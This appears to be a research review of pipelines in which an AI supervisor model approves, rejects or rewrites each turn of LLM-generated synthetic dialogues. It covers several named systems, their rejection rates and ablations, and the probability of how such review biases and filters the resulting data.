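# AI supervisors that approve or revise turns in synthetic dialogue generation, and the risks to data quality

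## How an AI supervisor reviews each turn of a synthetic conversation

Synthetic conversations are dialogues in which a large language model writes the lines of at least one speaker, and often both. *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* defines synthetic data more generally as artificial information that mirrors the statistical properties of a real dataset without containing any real person's records. A given set of conversations may not achieve this, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

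A turn is one speaker's message. The generator is the model that drafts it, whether it plays a user, an assistant, a therapist, a client, or an auditor probing another model for bad behaviour. Some pipelines add a supervisor, another model that reads each drafted turn before it enters the conversation and either approves it or sends it back for revision.

Much of this material is used for training. *FinToolSyn* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 149,000 dialogues, with close to nine turns each, generated to teach models to use financial software. Other conversations are used as tests. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests nine assistants with a simulated user who opens with a vague request and follows it with two more. Medical students also practise on simulated patients. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Kurtz, 2026) studies patients that run on the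 language model GPT-4o and can be interviewed at any hour. The student supplies half of the dialogue in these interviews, so a bad turn from the model misleads the student directly.

### Why one early turn matters

A language model generates each turn from the conversation so far, so an error in turn 3 becomes part of the input for every later turn.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives a simple formal model of the damage. A traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records a departure before six. In this model, c_j(x) = 1 if flight x satisfies the constraint that the assistant recorded at turn j. After i turns, the remaining flights are those with c_1(x) = … = c_i(x) = 1, a set that can shrink but never grow. The misreading removed the right flight, and further accurate information only narrows the list without restoring it. Every proposal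 is therefore wrong until someone finds and removes the bad constraint.

The best models get lost in multi-turn conversations less than they did in 2025, at least in code. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks given either in one message or piece by piece, and found an average drop of 39% in the piecemeal version. The models guessed early, relied on those guesses and did not recover. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in mathematics, then closed 75–100% of the gap through training. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition, though models lost more accuracy in databases, mathematics and tool actions. But builders of synthetic data often pick smaller models than these because they need to generate so many turns. The simulated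 user in *ToolTurns*, for instance, runs on Qwen3-32B, an open model chosen partly for its cost.

Simulated users can drift from their goals. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) examined 137 failures in 500 simulated workflows. Half of the deviations were goal drift, in which the simulated user skipped a step, settled for a fallback too soon, or did things out of order. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so almost all of the problems came from the simulated user.

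Errors can also spread from one conversation to the next if the speakers have memories. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Cohesive Conversations*, read the log of an earlier simulation in which 25 characters live in a village for a day. Jennifer told John that politics did not interest her, but John then told Giorgio that she was running for mayor. The word "collaboration" also spread between dialogues, and by the end of the day every character was collaborating with another. This spread is an example of homogenisation, a loss of variety in wording, content or course across a set of conversations, which can happen even if each dialogue looks normal on its own.

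### The loop

A supervisor is meant to stop the bad turn before anyone replies to it. The usual sequence is this:

1. The generator drafts a turn from its role instructions and the history of the conversation.
2. The supervisor reads the draft, together with some or all of the history, and compares it with written criteria.
3. The supervisor approves the draft or rejects it with comments.
4. After a rejection, the generator writes a revision with the comments in view, and the revision goes back to step 2.
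5. If the drafts keep failing, the pipeline stops at a fixed number of attempts and applies a fallback rule.
6. The surviving turn enters the history, and the other speaker's generator drafts a reply to it.

A supervisor is a judge, meaning a model that grades text, whose verdict affects what is generated next. Some pipelines respond to a rejection by resampling, which means drawing a new draft without giving the generator any comments. With or without comments, each rejection normally requires at least two more model calls, one to write a new draft and one to check it.

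In an invented example, a pipeline is writing a counselling session about drinking. The client's generator has a profile of a divorced 41-year-old nurse with two children who is unsure whether she wants to cut down. The supervisor has the same profile, along with criteria that the counsellor should reflect what the client has said before going further, give no advice she has not asked for, and assume no facts she has not mentioned. The counsellor's generator has only the conversation. In her latest turn, the client says she pours a glass once the children are asleep and has usually had three by the time she goes to bed.

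The counsellor's generator drafts: "Three glasses a night is a lot. You should ask your husband to keep wine out of the house." The supervisor rejects the draft, commenting that it gives advice the client didn't ask for, ignores what she described, and brings in a husband she has never mentioned. With those comments added to its prompt, the generator tries again: "So the first glass marks the end of the day, and then it tends to become three. How do you feel about that when you go up?" The supervisor approves this version, and the client's generator answers the question without ever receiving the remark about the husband.

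If the supervisor had approved the first draft, the client's generator might have corrected the counsellor, which would have made the session tense but believable. It might just as easily have played along and written the divorced client as married from then on. Resampling would also have discarded the draft, but the next attempt would have started from the same prompt, which did nothing to discourage the counsellor from giving advice again.

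The supervisor was plainly right about the husband. It is less clear whether it was right about the advice, because real counsellors are sometimes blunt, and a supervisor that always rejects bluntness will produce a dataset with no blunt counsellors. That would be selection bias, a shift in the data that arises because the supervisor approves some kinds of turn more often than others.

Two rates describe how well a supervisor sorts turns. The true approval rate is the share of sound turns it approves, and the true rejection rate is the share of flawed turns it rejects. Dataset users will care more about the residual error rate, the share of approved turns or conversations that are still flawed.

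### Whose turns, and against what standard

Which speaker needs a supervisor depends mostly on the purpose of the data. In a test of an assistant, a supervisor that revised the assistant's replies would distort the results. Gholami and colleagues therefore check only the simulated user. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) does the same in a test of coding agents, and Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in simulated conversations, has an approver for the auditor's turns. *CultureConverse* (2026) explicitly distinguishes between the two speakers' failures. Its pipeline retries a simulated user that returns nothing or breaks role, but keeps the tested model's weak answers and refusals because those are the findings.

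The priority reverses for training data, because the trained model will imitate the assistant's turns. *SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose conversations train a voice assistant, repairs the assistant's replies but not the user's. Huang and colleagues supervise both speakers but deliberately leave the outputs of the simulated software tools unchecked, because real tools are also unreliable and a model should encounter that in training.

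Supervisors differ in how much of the conversation they read. Yu and colleagues give theirs the full transcript but ask it to judge only the latest exchange. In *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the judge sees only the four most recent turns and marks each counselling reply ALLOW or REVISE. A short window takes little compute and keeps the review focused on the current reply, but the supervisor can't detect contradictions with anything outside that window.

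Chu and colleagues had to check each draft against a whole village's conversations, so their system searches for possible flaws first. To catch repetition, it retrieves the most similar earlier utterances. To catch inconsistency, it reduces past dialogues to short statements of who did what and runs a separate model over them to find contradictions. If the draft mentions an absent character, a model rates how likely the claim is to be invented. Only drafts that one of these checks flags go on to a full diagnosis, so a flaw that the search misses never reaches the supervisor.

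Some supervisors are given facts that the generator lacks. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients who forget, ramble and panic, for a medical model to diagnose. The patient's generator receives the medical record without the diagnosis, just as a real patient would arrive without one. The supervisor receives both. It splits each draft into single medical claims, looks up related terms in an index of medical vocabulary, and compares the results with the record. If the patient takes metoprolol, which treats high blood pressure, the supervisor accepts "I take my blood pressure pill." It rejects "I take my diabetes pill" if the record contains no such drug. Because the supervisor also has the diagnosis, it can catch drafts that reveal it.

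Hidden facts can still leak through the supervisor's comments. In the counselling example, the supervisor wrote that the client had not mentioned a husband. If it had written that she was divorced, the counsellor's next draft could have used a fact that a real counsellor would not have known at that point.

The standard a supervisor applies can change during the dialogue or depend partly on the supervisor's own knowledge. In *FinToolSyn*, the supervisor checks turns against a plan for the dialogue and can rewrite the remaining part of the plan. For example, if the plan has the user asking why a share price fell, but the tool reports that it rose, the supervisor changes the plan. In *SALMONN-duo*, the supervisor receives the hidden question that started the conversation and writes the reference answer itself, whereas for single questions Yu and colleagues gave the same model the true answer.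 If the supervisor's knowledge is wrong, it can approve a wrong answer for the training data.

The choice of model therefore matters. Yu and colleagues use models from three different families for user, assistant and supervisor, so that they do not share the same gaps in knowledge. Gholami and colleagues use one model to draft, check and fix. This risks both shared gaps and self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate text from itself or a related model above equally good text from elsewhere. Brehme and colleagues pair a newer generator, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with an older and lighter supervisor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This saves money, but the lighter model has to find faults in the stronger model's output.

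### Verdicts, repairs and running out of attempts

The simplest verdict is a yes or no. *SWE-DIVE* adds a reason and a suggestion to each no. In *ToolTurns*, the supervisor also lists which of eleven kinds of violation it found. In *VeriSim*, a single fabricated claim fails the whole turn. Chu and colleagues use a severity score with a threshold, so a builder can adjust the supervisor's strictness without rewriting its instructions. They also run the diagnosis several times and keep the most severe result, which makes rejection more likely.

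After a turn is rejected, the original generator can rewrite it from comments, as in the counselling example. But Chu and colleagues found that the generator often returned nearly the same sentence even with the comments, since most of its prompt had not changed. They alternated between two differently worded prompts to avoid this repetition.

In *ToolTurns*, a separate call to the model, known as the fixer, rewrites the user's message. The fixer has instructions to keep the message's intent, and its version goes straight into the conversation. In *SALMONN-duo*, the supervisor supplies the correct answer, and the assistant's generator puts it into words after a short filler phrase about checking, so the reply keeps the assistant's voice.

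*UserSWE* (2026) uses human supervisors. A reviewer can pause the simulation before a user's turn is sent and check whether a real user could plausibly say it and whether it reveals the cause of the software fault. If the turn fails, the reviewers change the prompt, rule or information that produced it and generate it again, rather than editing the turn itself. Each change applies to every later turn, and the whole review took 50 hours of human work. A model supervisor that comments on one turn at a time may have to repeat the same comment thousands of times.

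Systems differ most in what they do when a turn keeps failing review. *SWE-DIVE* regenerates the turn until the supervisor approves it, and limits only the number of turns in the conversation. Chu and colleagues keep the last draft after a set number of rounds, which puts turns already known to be suspect into the data and raises the residual error rate. *One Battle After Another* (2025) passes unresolved turns to a person. In *FABRIC* (2025), the judgement on a turn can end the dialogue. Yu and colleagues discard the conversation if they cannot validate a turn it needs.

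If two revisions fail to fix a flagged claim, Mansouri and colleagues replace the turn with a stock reply in which the patient is unsure and asks for a different question. The first revision fixed 23% of the claims that their supervisor flagged and the second fixed 74%, leaving 3% for the stock reply. With a cap of one revision, 77% would have ended in this evasive reply. No fabrication that the supervisor caught reached the medical model, but the stock reply guarantees that result, which does not cover fabrications that the supervisor missed.

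Discarding failed conversations leaves a dataset that is easier than the builder specified, because hard conversations fail more often than easy ones. To prevent a similar shift during repair, *OmniVChat* (2026), a pipeline for dialogues with sound and video, keeps each dialogue's assigned scenario through every retry. Otherwise, a difficult dialogue that failed could come back as a simple one that passed. The pipeline also limits the number of retries, so some loss of hard cases seems unavoidable.

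### Filtering, choosing among drafts, and where the loop came from

Inspecting a finished conversation costs less than reviewing each turn as it is written. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice assistants recover from interruptions, has one model scan each complete conversation, send repairable faults to another model and discard conversations that can't be repaired. One fault it looks for is a user reacting to words that the assistant had not yet spoken when it was interrupted. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) has a critic comment on an entire counselling session and a model rewrite the whole script. Late inspection lets the reviewer see how the conversation turned out, but every later turn was a reply to the original wording, so a repair in turn 3 can leave turn 4 answering a sentence that no longer exists. Rewriting the full script avoids this, but one model then writes both speakers at once.

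The generator can also write several drafts of a turn and have a judge pick the best. The judge doesn't explain what was wrong with the rejected drafts, and if all the drafts share a fault, the chosen one has it too. Chu and colleagues compared this method with their own loop of screening and revision. GPT-4 found factual problems in 25.5% of dialogues when a model picked the best of three drafts, 24.5% in the original simulation, and 19.0% with screening and revision. The comparison is not quite even, because the best-of-three dialogues averaged 15.5 turns and the revised ones 10.3, so the longer dialogues had more room for mistakes.

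*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into stages that include acquiring data, selecting it and refining a model's outputs as it produces them. Filtering is part of selection. The supervised loop uses refinement to acquire data, so it draws on earlier work that had little to do with simulated conversations.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle, and revised it. The revised answers became training data. In *Self-Refine* (2023), by Aman Madaan and colleagues, one model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own drafts without further training, on tasks that included writing a reply in a dialogue. Later that year, *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, by Pegah Jandaghi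 and colleagues, applied a generator and a critic to conversations between invented personas. The critic selected the best finished conversations, which became examples for the generator's next round. By 2024, Chu and colleagues were checking each utterance before the other character replied.

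## What the builders of supervised pipelines report

Most public information about supervised generation comes from the people who built the pipelines. Each paper typically describes one system that worked well enough to publish, and reports how much data it produced and sometimes how much it discarded. These papers can show that a design is feasible at a certain scale, and they often record failures that nobody predicted. But they can't establish that the supervisor made the data good. The capable generator, detailed prompts and several filters in the same pipeline could also explain the quality, and builders rarely rerun the pipeline without the supervisor to see what changes.

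### Checking turns against a plan or a record

The supervisor in *FinToolSyn* runs on DeepSeek-V3.1 and checks turns written by Qwen3-235B, which plays the user, the assistant and the software tools. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the user is an anxious investor with ten years' experience but little knowledge of finance. The plan is for him to ask about the credit risk of a fund he owns and then what to do about it.

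Every message from the investor has to pass two tests. In the confusion test, the supervisor compares the draft with another message and picks the one a real user with this persona would have sent. In one example, the draft is a question about the credit risk of Fund 019667, and the other message is a question about how to measure the default risk of credit funds in general. The supervisor picks the draft because a worried owner would name his own fund. The quality test checks whether the message follows the plan in topic and action, sounds like the persona, and obeys a list of style rules.

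The supervisor checks whether the assistant needed a tool for its reply, chose the right one and filled in the parameters correctly. When the investor asks whether to hold the fund or buy more, the assistant asks about his risk tolerance before giving advice. The supervisor approves this and adds a round to the plan so that the investor can answer.

The confusion test is less demanding than it looks, because the comparison favors the synthetic message. In Huang and colleagues' example, the generator wrote its message for a specific persona, an investor with ten years of experience, while whoever wrote the comparison message knew nothing about him. They describe the comparison messages as real-world samples, yet in both rounds the supervisor chose the synthetic message and reported traces of AI writing in the other one. In the second round, the supervisor marked the comparison message down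 because its writer claimed to be a novice, which contradicts the investor's experience. So a draft can pass by matching its persona, whether or not it resembles what people write.

The style rules narrow the data more directly. After the first message, the user may not greet the assistant or say "please" or "thank you", and each message must be short and keep to one point. Plenty of real customers are polite, and some ask three questions in one message. A supervisor that enforces these rules will keep nearly all such customers out of a dataset of 149,000 dialogues. The builders wrote this selection bias into the criteria, presumably because language models tend to be wordy and overpolite when they play users.

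Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Narr*, could check dialogues against counsellors' anonymised notes on 224 students at a Chinese university, a firmer reference than a plan. They used the notes to produce 981 counselling dialogues, averaging just over eleven exchanges each. A tree of topics guides the counsellor's questions, and a separate component fills out sparse notes by adding invented but harmless experiences for the student, such as a quarrel in a dormitory.

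The supervisor built by Chen and colleagues reads every exchange along with the recent history, the current topic, the notes and the student's profile. It also has a running memory of psychological clues, made up of important keywords from recent turns and the passages they came from. It checks whether the exchange is ethically safe, stays on topic, agrees with the notes and fits the diagnosis on file. Chen and colleagues wanted to prevent errors such as a model escalating a student's mild anxiety into thoughts of suicide.

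Chen and colleagues also wanted to avoid writing many near-identical dialogues from a note with little content, so they based the number of dialogues on the note's Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a text contains. They turned the *n* sentences of a note into vectors, put the cosine similarities between them in a matrix *K*, and took the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of *K*/*n*. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), which is 1 if all the sentences mean the same thing and *n* if they have nothing in common. The notes' average score was 4.39, and each student received 4.38 dialogues on average. However, they scored only the notes and did not measure how much the dialogues about each student differed from one another, which is where homogenisation would appear.

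### Who writes the correction

The voice assistant in *SALMONN-duo* can answer a question itself or delegate it to a stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B plays the assistant, and the larger Qwen3.6-27B supervises and supplies the reference for repairs. For each exchange, the supervisor records whether the user asked for something and whether the assistant answered correctly.

The verdict therefore also serves as a training label. The voice assistant learns to delegate the sort of question where the supervisor repaired the turn, and to answer alone where the supervisor approved it. If the supervisor approves a wrong answer, the assistant learns the error and also learns not to delegate that sort of question.

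When Yu and colleagues' pipeline repairs a reply, it rejects opening filler phrases that repeat earlier ones in the conversation or come from a short list of stock phrases. Without that check, thousands of replies might have opened with "Let me look that up." The instructions also forbid the assistant to mention a mistake or a correction. This helps hide the repair, but it also means that the repairs contain no examples of an assistant admitting it was wrong.

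In *Note2Narr*, the supervisor writes the correction itself and can replace either speaker's words. The new text goes straight into the dialogue, and its keywords go into the memory so that the system does not raise the same problem again. This is quick, but every rewrite adds the supervisor's style to the data.

Neither pipeline reviews the content of a corrected turn a second time. Yu and colleagues check the repaired reply only for length, format and wording, and Chen and colleagues treat a rewritten exchange as resolved. This is risky because the first revision often failed in *VeriSim*. Repairs made with access to the right answer should succeed more often, but neither team reports the success rate. In *FinToolSyn*, the generator's output must pass the supervisor's review again after each correction, and a dialogue that runs out of attempts is discarded.

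### Reviews of longer stretches

*Jais 3* (2026), a report by the Jais Team on six Arabic language models, describes 12,255 synthetic conversations used to train them. A planner first writes a blueprint for each conversation. One model then plays the user, and another, which doesn't see the blueprint, plays the assistant. The judges are mostly applied after a conversation has been written, so the pipeline is closer to a strict filter with repairs than to a live supervisor. Both the writers and the judges are Qwen and Gemma models.

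About two thirds of the conversations train a model to use a fact from earlier in the conversation. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy and, several turns later, ask for a dessert recipe without repeating it. An audit checks that the early fact is present and unambiguous, that at least one exchange separates it from the last question, and that the last question doesn't restate it. If a conversation narrowly fails, the pipeline repairs it and audits it again. Many others that fail are still decent, so the team reconsiders them for a general set. In that set, both judges examine every assistant turn.

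To check the final answer, the pipeline has a model write a new one from the visible conversation alone, with the existing answer hidden, and shows the new answer to the judges. This guards against a judge that approves whatever answer it sees. The pipeline keeps the conversation only if both judges approve. A model also answers every earlier assistant turn again, this time writing out its reasoning, and each new answer must agree with the old one. A correct but unusual answer could fail this check because a second attempt is unlikely to reproduce it.

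The Jais Team requires agreement between two model families because an error specific to one is unlikely to occur in the other. But the two can share errors, as the team found with a different dataset of 1.38 million questions and answers about Arab countries. Qwen and Gemma both fact-checked every answer without outside sources. The team still had to compare answers on the most error-prone topics with Arabic Wikipedia, because the generator and both judges sometimes got the same fact wrong. Qwen flagged dialect and general answers more often, while the problems that only Gemma flagged were more often genuine errors, usually a wrong name. Most of the 12,255 conversations had no outside source against which to check the models' judgments.

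*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE, an older medical system from Google that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. In its simulated consultations, AMIE played the patient, the doctor, a moderator and a critic. The critic commented on the doctor's empathy, professionalism and coherence, and the doctor used the comments to improve its side of the dialogue. The improved dialogues then became training data for the next version of AMIE, which repeated the process.

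Because the builders had assigned each simulated patient a disease, they could also remove dialogues in which the doctor failed to diagnose it. This is a more objective test than a critic's opinion of empathy, but it favours diseases that are easy to recognise from a chat and can discard excellent consultations that end with the wrong diagnosis. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the critic could improve the dialogues only as far as they could describe good dialogue in instructions, the critic could give useful feedback, and AMIE could act on it. For instance, they required every consultation to end with a diagnosis and a plan, which they concede is unrealistic for some conditions.

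In *Review-Instruct* (2025), several reviewer models criticise the assistant's answer, and another model, the chairman, uses their criticisms to write the user's next question. If the reviewers find an explanation shallow, the user asks for the missing detail. The conversation becomes harder, and the weak answer stays in it. This method may suit a dataset meant to contain probing follow-up questions, but a model trained on the assistant's turns will learn from the weak answers too.

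*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) has the simplest of these designs, filtering conversations only after they are finished. It reports a violation rate of 1.94% after filtering, and few papers on supervised pipelines give a residual error rate this clearly.

### How much the reviewers rejected

| Pipeline | What the reviewing model checks | What follows a bad review | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinToolSyn*, Huang and colleagues | User messages and assistant replies, against a plan, a persona and the tools' requirements | Feedback and another attempt, then discard | Under 10% discarded; experts accepted 94.2% of a sample |
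| *SALMONN-duo*, Yu and colleagues | The assistant's latest reply, against the supervisor's own knowledge | The assistant rewrites from a reference answer | 13.4% of replies to questions needed help |
| *Note2Narr*, Chen and colleagues | Each exchange, against notes, profile and diagnosis | The supervisor rewrites either speaker | 981 dialogues; 0.17% of their facts contradict the notes |
| *Jais 3* | Assistant turns and a fresh final answer, once the conversation exists | Repair, transfer to the general set, or rejection | 12,255 conversations kept |
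| AMIE, Tu and colleagues | The doctor's side of a consultation | The doctor improves its side using the comments; wrong diagnoses drop out | 11,686 dialogues per training round |
| *Review-Instruct* | The assistant's answer | The criticism shapes the next question | No rejections to count |
| *Mind2Dialogue* | The finished conversation | Filtering | 1.94% violation rate after filtering |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the pipelines. Huang and colleagues come closest to a full account. They discarded fewer than 10% of their samples, most often because the assistant had invented an identifier. For example, when asked about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, it might look up "Moutai" instead of the code the tool needed, 600519.SH. The next most common cause was a tool that worked but returned nothing, for example because a company had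 not published a report on the date in question. In the rest, the supervisor kept finding an inconsistency that the generator could not fix.

Huang and colleagues want the model to encounter unreliable tools in training, but they discard dialogues in which a tool finds no data. A financial assistant will often have to tell a customer that a figure doesn't exist, and some of the discarded dialogues could have taught it to do so.

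Annotators with at least three years' experience in finance accepted 94.2% of a random sample of the data. If the sample is representative, about 5.8% of the 149,000 dialogues, or roughly 8,600, are flawed by the annotators' standard. Huang and colleagues do not give the sample size, so the estimate's margin of error is unknown.

They also leave out the share of first drafts that the supervisor approved, and a low discard rate is a poor substitute for it. Suppose a dialogue has nine turns, each turn gets three attempts, and the pipeline discards the dialogue if any turn fails all three. If the supervisor rejects 22% of drafts, independently each time, the chance that a given turn fails three times is 0.22³, about 1.1%, and only about 9% of dialogues are discarded. The supervisor's preferences would still shape this dataset far more than one in which it rejected 2% of drafts.

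For *SALMONN-duo*, the share of replies that the supervisor replaced can be worked out from the training labels. The 36,000 conversations have 10–15 rounds each, and 61.2% of the assistant's turns respond to a question. Of these responses, 13.4% needed the stronger model, which in this pipeline means the supervisor judged the first reply wrong. It therefore approved 86.6% of the replies to questions and replaced about 8% of all assistant turns, or roughly 30,000 to 44,000 replies. These figures cover only the conversations that Yu and colleagues kept, and they do not report how many they discarded.

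The 13.4% looks low beside another result in the same paper. Yu and colleagues also checked the same assistant model's answers to single questions, drawn from the same three collections, against known correct answers, and 36.6% of those questions needed delegation. Some of the gap probably arises because casual conversations drift from hard trivia to easier remarks. Different labelling rules probably contribute too, since each single question got three sampled answers and the supervisor accepts any reasonable reply to a request for an opinion. But the supervisor has no answer key, and approving many wrong answers would also produce a gap like this. Yu and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the supervisor conversations built on questions with known answers.

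*Jais 3* does not report how many conversations its judges rejected, but it gives an approval rate for another dataset. The team generated responses to variations on 1,761 religious and regional prompts that an earlier model had handled badly. A single judge approved only 38.9% of the responses and flagged more than 10,000 factual errors and about 1,400 unsafe answers. The team then required approval from two judges. It trained on about 15,600 examples from this set but does not report how many attempts they took.

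On a different task in the same project, one Gemma model wrote 812,160 translations and transliterations, then judged them itself, and 91.3% passed both its review and some mechanical checks. The prompts in the religious set were hard by design, so the difference in rates doesn't measure self-preference, but it does show that an approval rate means little without knowledge of the task and the judge.

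AMIE's figure of 11,686 dialogues also doesn't show how many the diagnosis filter removed. Tu and colleagues generated four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones, which comes to exactly 11,686, so the figure counts the dialogues they set out to generate. For *Note2Narr*, Chen and colleagues give three examples of details that the supervisor revised, but they don't report how often it revised an exchange.

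All the human checks in these papers cover material that the pipeline kept. None of the papers reports a human review of the rejected drafts to see how many were fine. They therefore don't give the true approval rate or any direct evidence of which kinds of good turns the supervisor tends to exclude.

### Comparisons with a part removed

Several builders ran ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure what changes. Huang and colleagues compared models trained on different versions of their data. Their full method starts with the user's question and then looks for suitable tools, while the older approach starts with a tool and writes a question to fit it. Models trained on data from the full method averaged 55.9 points on the team's financial benchmark, compared with 39.5 for the older approach and 50.4 for the base model without this training. Using a fixed list of candidate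 tools, instead of retrieving tools as the dialogue went on, lowered the score by about one point.

All of these versions concern where questions and tools come from. Huang and colleagues nonetheless credit the supervised loop with preventing errors from building up over long conversations, citing the trained models' good performance on multi-turn tasks. To support that claim, they would need a comparison with a dataset made without the supervisor, because the models could have learned to handle long conversations just by training on a hundred thousand of them.

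Chen and colleagues did test their system without its supervisor. They used another model, Qwen3-235B, to extract individual facts from each dialogue and count those that contradicted the notes. Faithfulness, the share of facts without a contradiction, was 99.83% for the full system and 98.00% with neither the supervisor nor its memory. Including both therefore reduced contradictions from one fact in 50 to about one in 590, which would be a substantial benefit.

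A third version, with only one of the two components removed, scored 99.24%, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. Chen and colleagues describe it in the text as the system without the supervisor, but their results table lists it as the system with the supervisor and without the memory. If the text is right, removing the supervisor alone lowered the score by 0.6 points. If the table is right, the paper has no test of removing the supervisor alone, and the supervisor added 1.2 points in a system without the memory.

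Other rows in the same table raise doubts about the measure. Removing the topic tree reduced faithfulness to 97.80%, slightly lower than removing the supervisor and memory, even though the supervisor was still checking for contradictions. Removing the component that invents experiences reduced it to 98.28%, although a system that invents less would be expected to produce fewer contradictions. Either the components interact in some unexplained way or differences of one or two points are partly noise. The measure also counts only contradictions, so an invented symptom that the notes neither mention nor exclude does not lower the score.

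Five psychologists and counsellors scored 49 dialogues from *Note2Narr* and 49 from MDD-5K, an earlier set of simulated diagnostic conversations. *Note2Narr* scored much higher on authenticity (8.66 out of 10 against 7.50) but slightly lower on consistency (8.47 against 8.60), the quality that its supervisor most directly protects. The three practising counsellors preferred MDD-5K on consistency, while the two academics preferred *Note2Narr*. The two datasets come from different patients and pipelines, so neither difference can be attributed to the supervisor alone.

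Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also generating dialogues from the same 49 records in two simpler ways. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the full system scored 9.31 on average, two models playing roles without the added components scored 8.33, and a single prompt scored 7.69. The gap of about one point between the full system and plain role-play reflects the combined effect of the topic tree, the invented experiences, the memory and the supervisor.

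Chen and colleagues also tested whether the dialogues preserve useful information, by training classifiers to predict students' diagnoses from them. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.739, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Classifiers that used only the students' structured profiles reached 0.604 at best. But the supervisor had checked every exchange against the student's diagnosis and rewritten those that didn't fit, including exchanges with the test students. Some of the predictability may therefore come from the supervisor making the simulated students more typical of their diagnoses than the real ones. Masking the names of diseases barely changed performance, which rules out leakage through the names themselves but not the possibility that the supervisor removed atypical symptoms.

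Tu and colleagues found that AMIE's simulated dialogues scored higher on four scales from a clinical examination after the critic's feedback than before it. This is closer to a test of the critic than anything in *FinToolSyn*, although an automated rater did the scoring. That rater agreed well with specialist doctors, so the scores are probably meaningful for the qualities it measured. They don't measure other changes, such as whether the simulated doctor's questions became more alike from one patient to the next.

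AMIE's best-known result is weaker evidence of the critic's effect. In text consultations with actors playing patients, specialist doctors rated AMIE above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 scales. But AMIE had also trained on 89,027 transcripts of real medical visits and several sets of medical questions, and it worked through a chain of reasoning before each reply. Any of these could account for much of its lead.

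*Review-Instruct* reports that removing its review stage made the questions less varied and less difficult. This is good evidence that reviews can steer a conversation, but it tells us little about supervisors that approve or reject turns, because the reviewers in *Review-Instruct* never exclude a turn. The direct test of such a supervisor is to run the same pipeline with and without it, changing nothing else, as Kim and colleagues did with *PAIR-SAFE*.

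## What the mathematics of approval and revision predicts

Probability theory can predict some effects of a supervisor before the pipeline runs, using only a few quantities, such as how often the supervisor approves each kind of turn. The calculations are exact for a simplified pipeline and show which design choices matter most, but only experiments can show whether a real pipeline behaves the same way.

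### How resampling changes the mix of turns

Suppose that, given the conversation so far, the generator drafts turn x with probability p(x) and the supervisor approves it with probability a(x). The overall approval rate is A = Σ p(x)a(x). If every rejection leads to a fresh draft from the same prompt, x can enter the conversation on the first attempt, with probability p(x)a(x), on the second, with probability (1 − A)p(x)a(x), and so on. The sum of this series is the probability that x ends up in the conversation:

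q(x) = p(x)a(x) / A

Statisticians call this method rejection sampling, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits it to von Neumann in 1951. Statisticians normally choose a(x) to produce a target distribution, but the builder of a dialogue pipeline writes criteria that determine a(x) and gets whatever distribution results.

The supervisor multiplies each turn's expected share of the data by a(x)/A, where a(x) is the turn's chance of approval and A is the average chance. Turns with an above-average chance of approval therefore become more common. A supervisor that rejected half of all drafts at random would double the number of drafts needed but leave each turn's expected share unchanged, because selection bias comes only from differences in a(x) between turns.

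Those differences can narrow the data or shift it. Suppose a simulated user's message lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 words and a standard deviation of 10. If the supervisor rejects everything outside 30–50 words, the mean stays at 40 but the standard deviation falls to 5.4. If it rejects everything over 40 words, the standard deviation still falls, and the mean drops to 32. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses truncated bell curves like these to study repeated training on filtered data.

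Selection can also increase variety. If 80% of drafts are of a common kind and 20% are of a rare kind, and the supervisor approves 30% of the common drafts and 90% of the rare ones, the rare kind makes up 43% of the approved drafts.

The approval rate, A, limits how much the supervisor can change the distribution of a single turn. The final turn differs from the first draft only if the supervisor rejected that draft, so the share of any kind of turn can rise or fall by at most 1 − A, or eight percentage points at 92% approval. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if the supervisor always reaches the same verdict on the same turn, the KL divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is exactly −log A. These limits apply only to a single turn with a fixed history. Small shifts can add up over a conversation because each turn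 influences the next.

### How many flaws get through

Let f be the share of drafts that are flawed, T the true approval rate and R the true rejection rate. With resampling, the residual error rate is

f(1 − R) / [f(1 − R) + (1 − f)T]

If a supervisor with a true approval rate of 96% and a true rejection rate of 25% reviews 1,000 drafts, 200 of them flawed, it approves 768 sound drafts and 150 flawed ones, so 16.3% of approved turns are flawed. Raising the true rejection rate to 80% would reduce that share to 5.0% (40 of 808). Raising the true approval rate to 100% instead would reduce it only to 15.8% (150 of 950).

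The weaker supervisor approves 92% of drafts. A perfect supervisor would also approve 92% if 8% of drafts were flawed, so a builder can't infer data quality from the approval rate without measuring the supervisor's errors.

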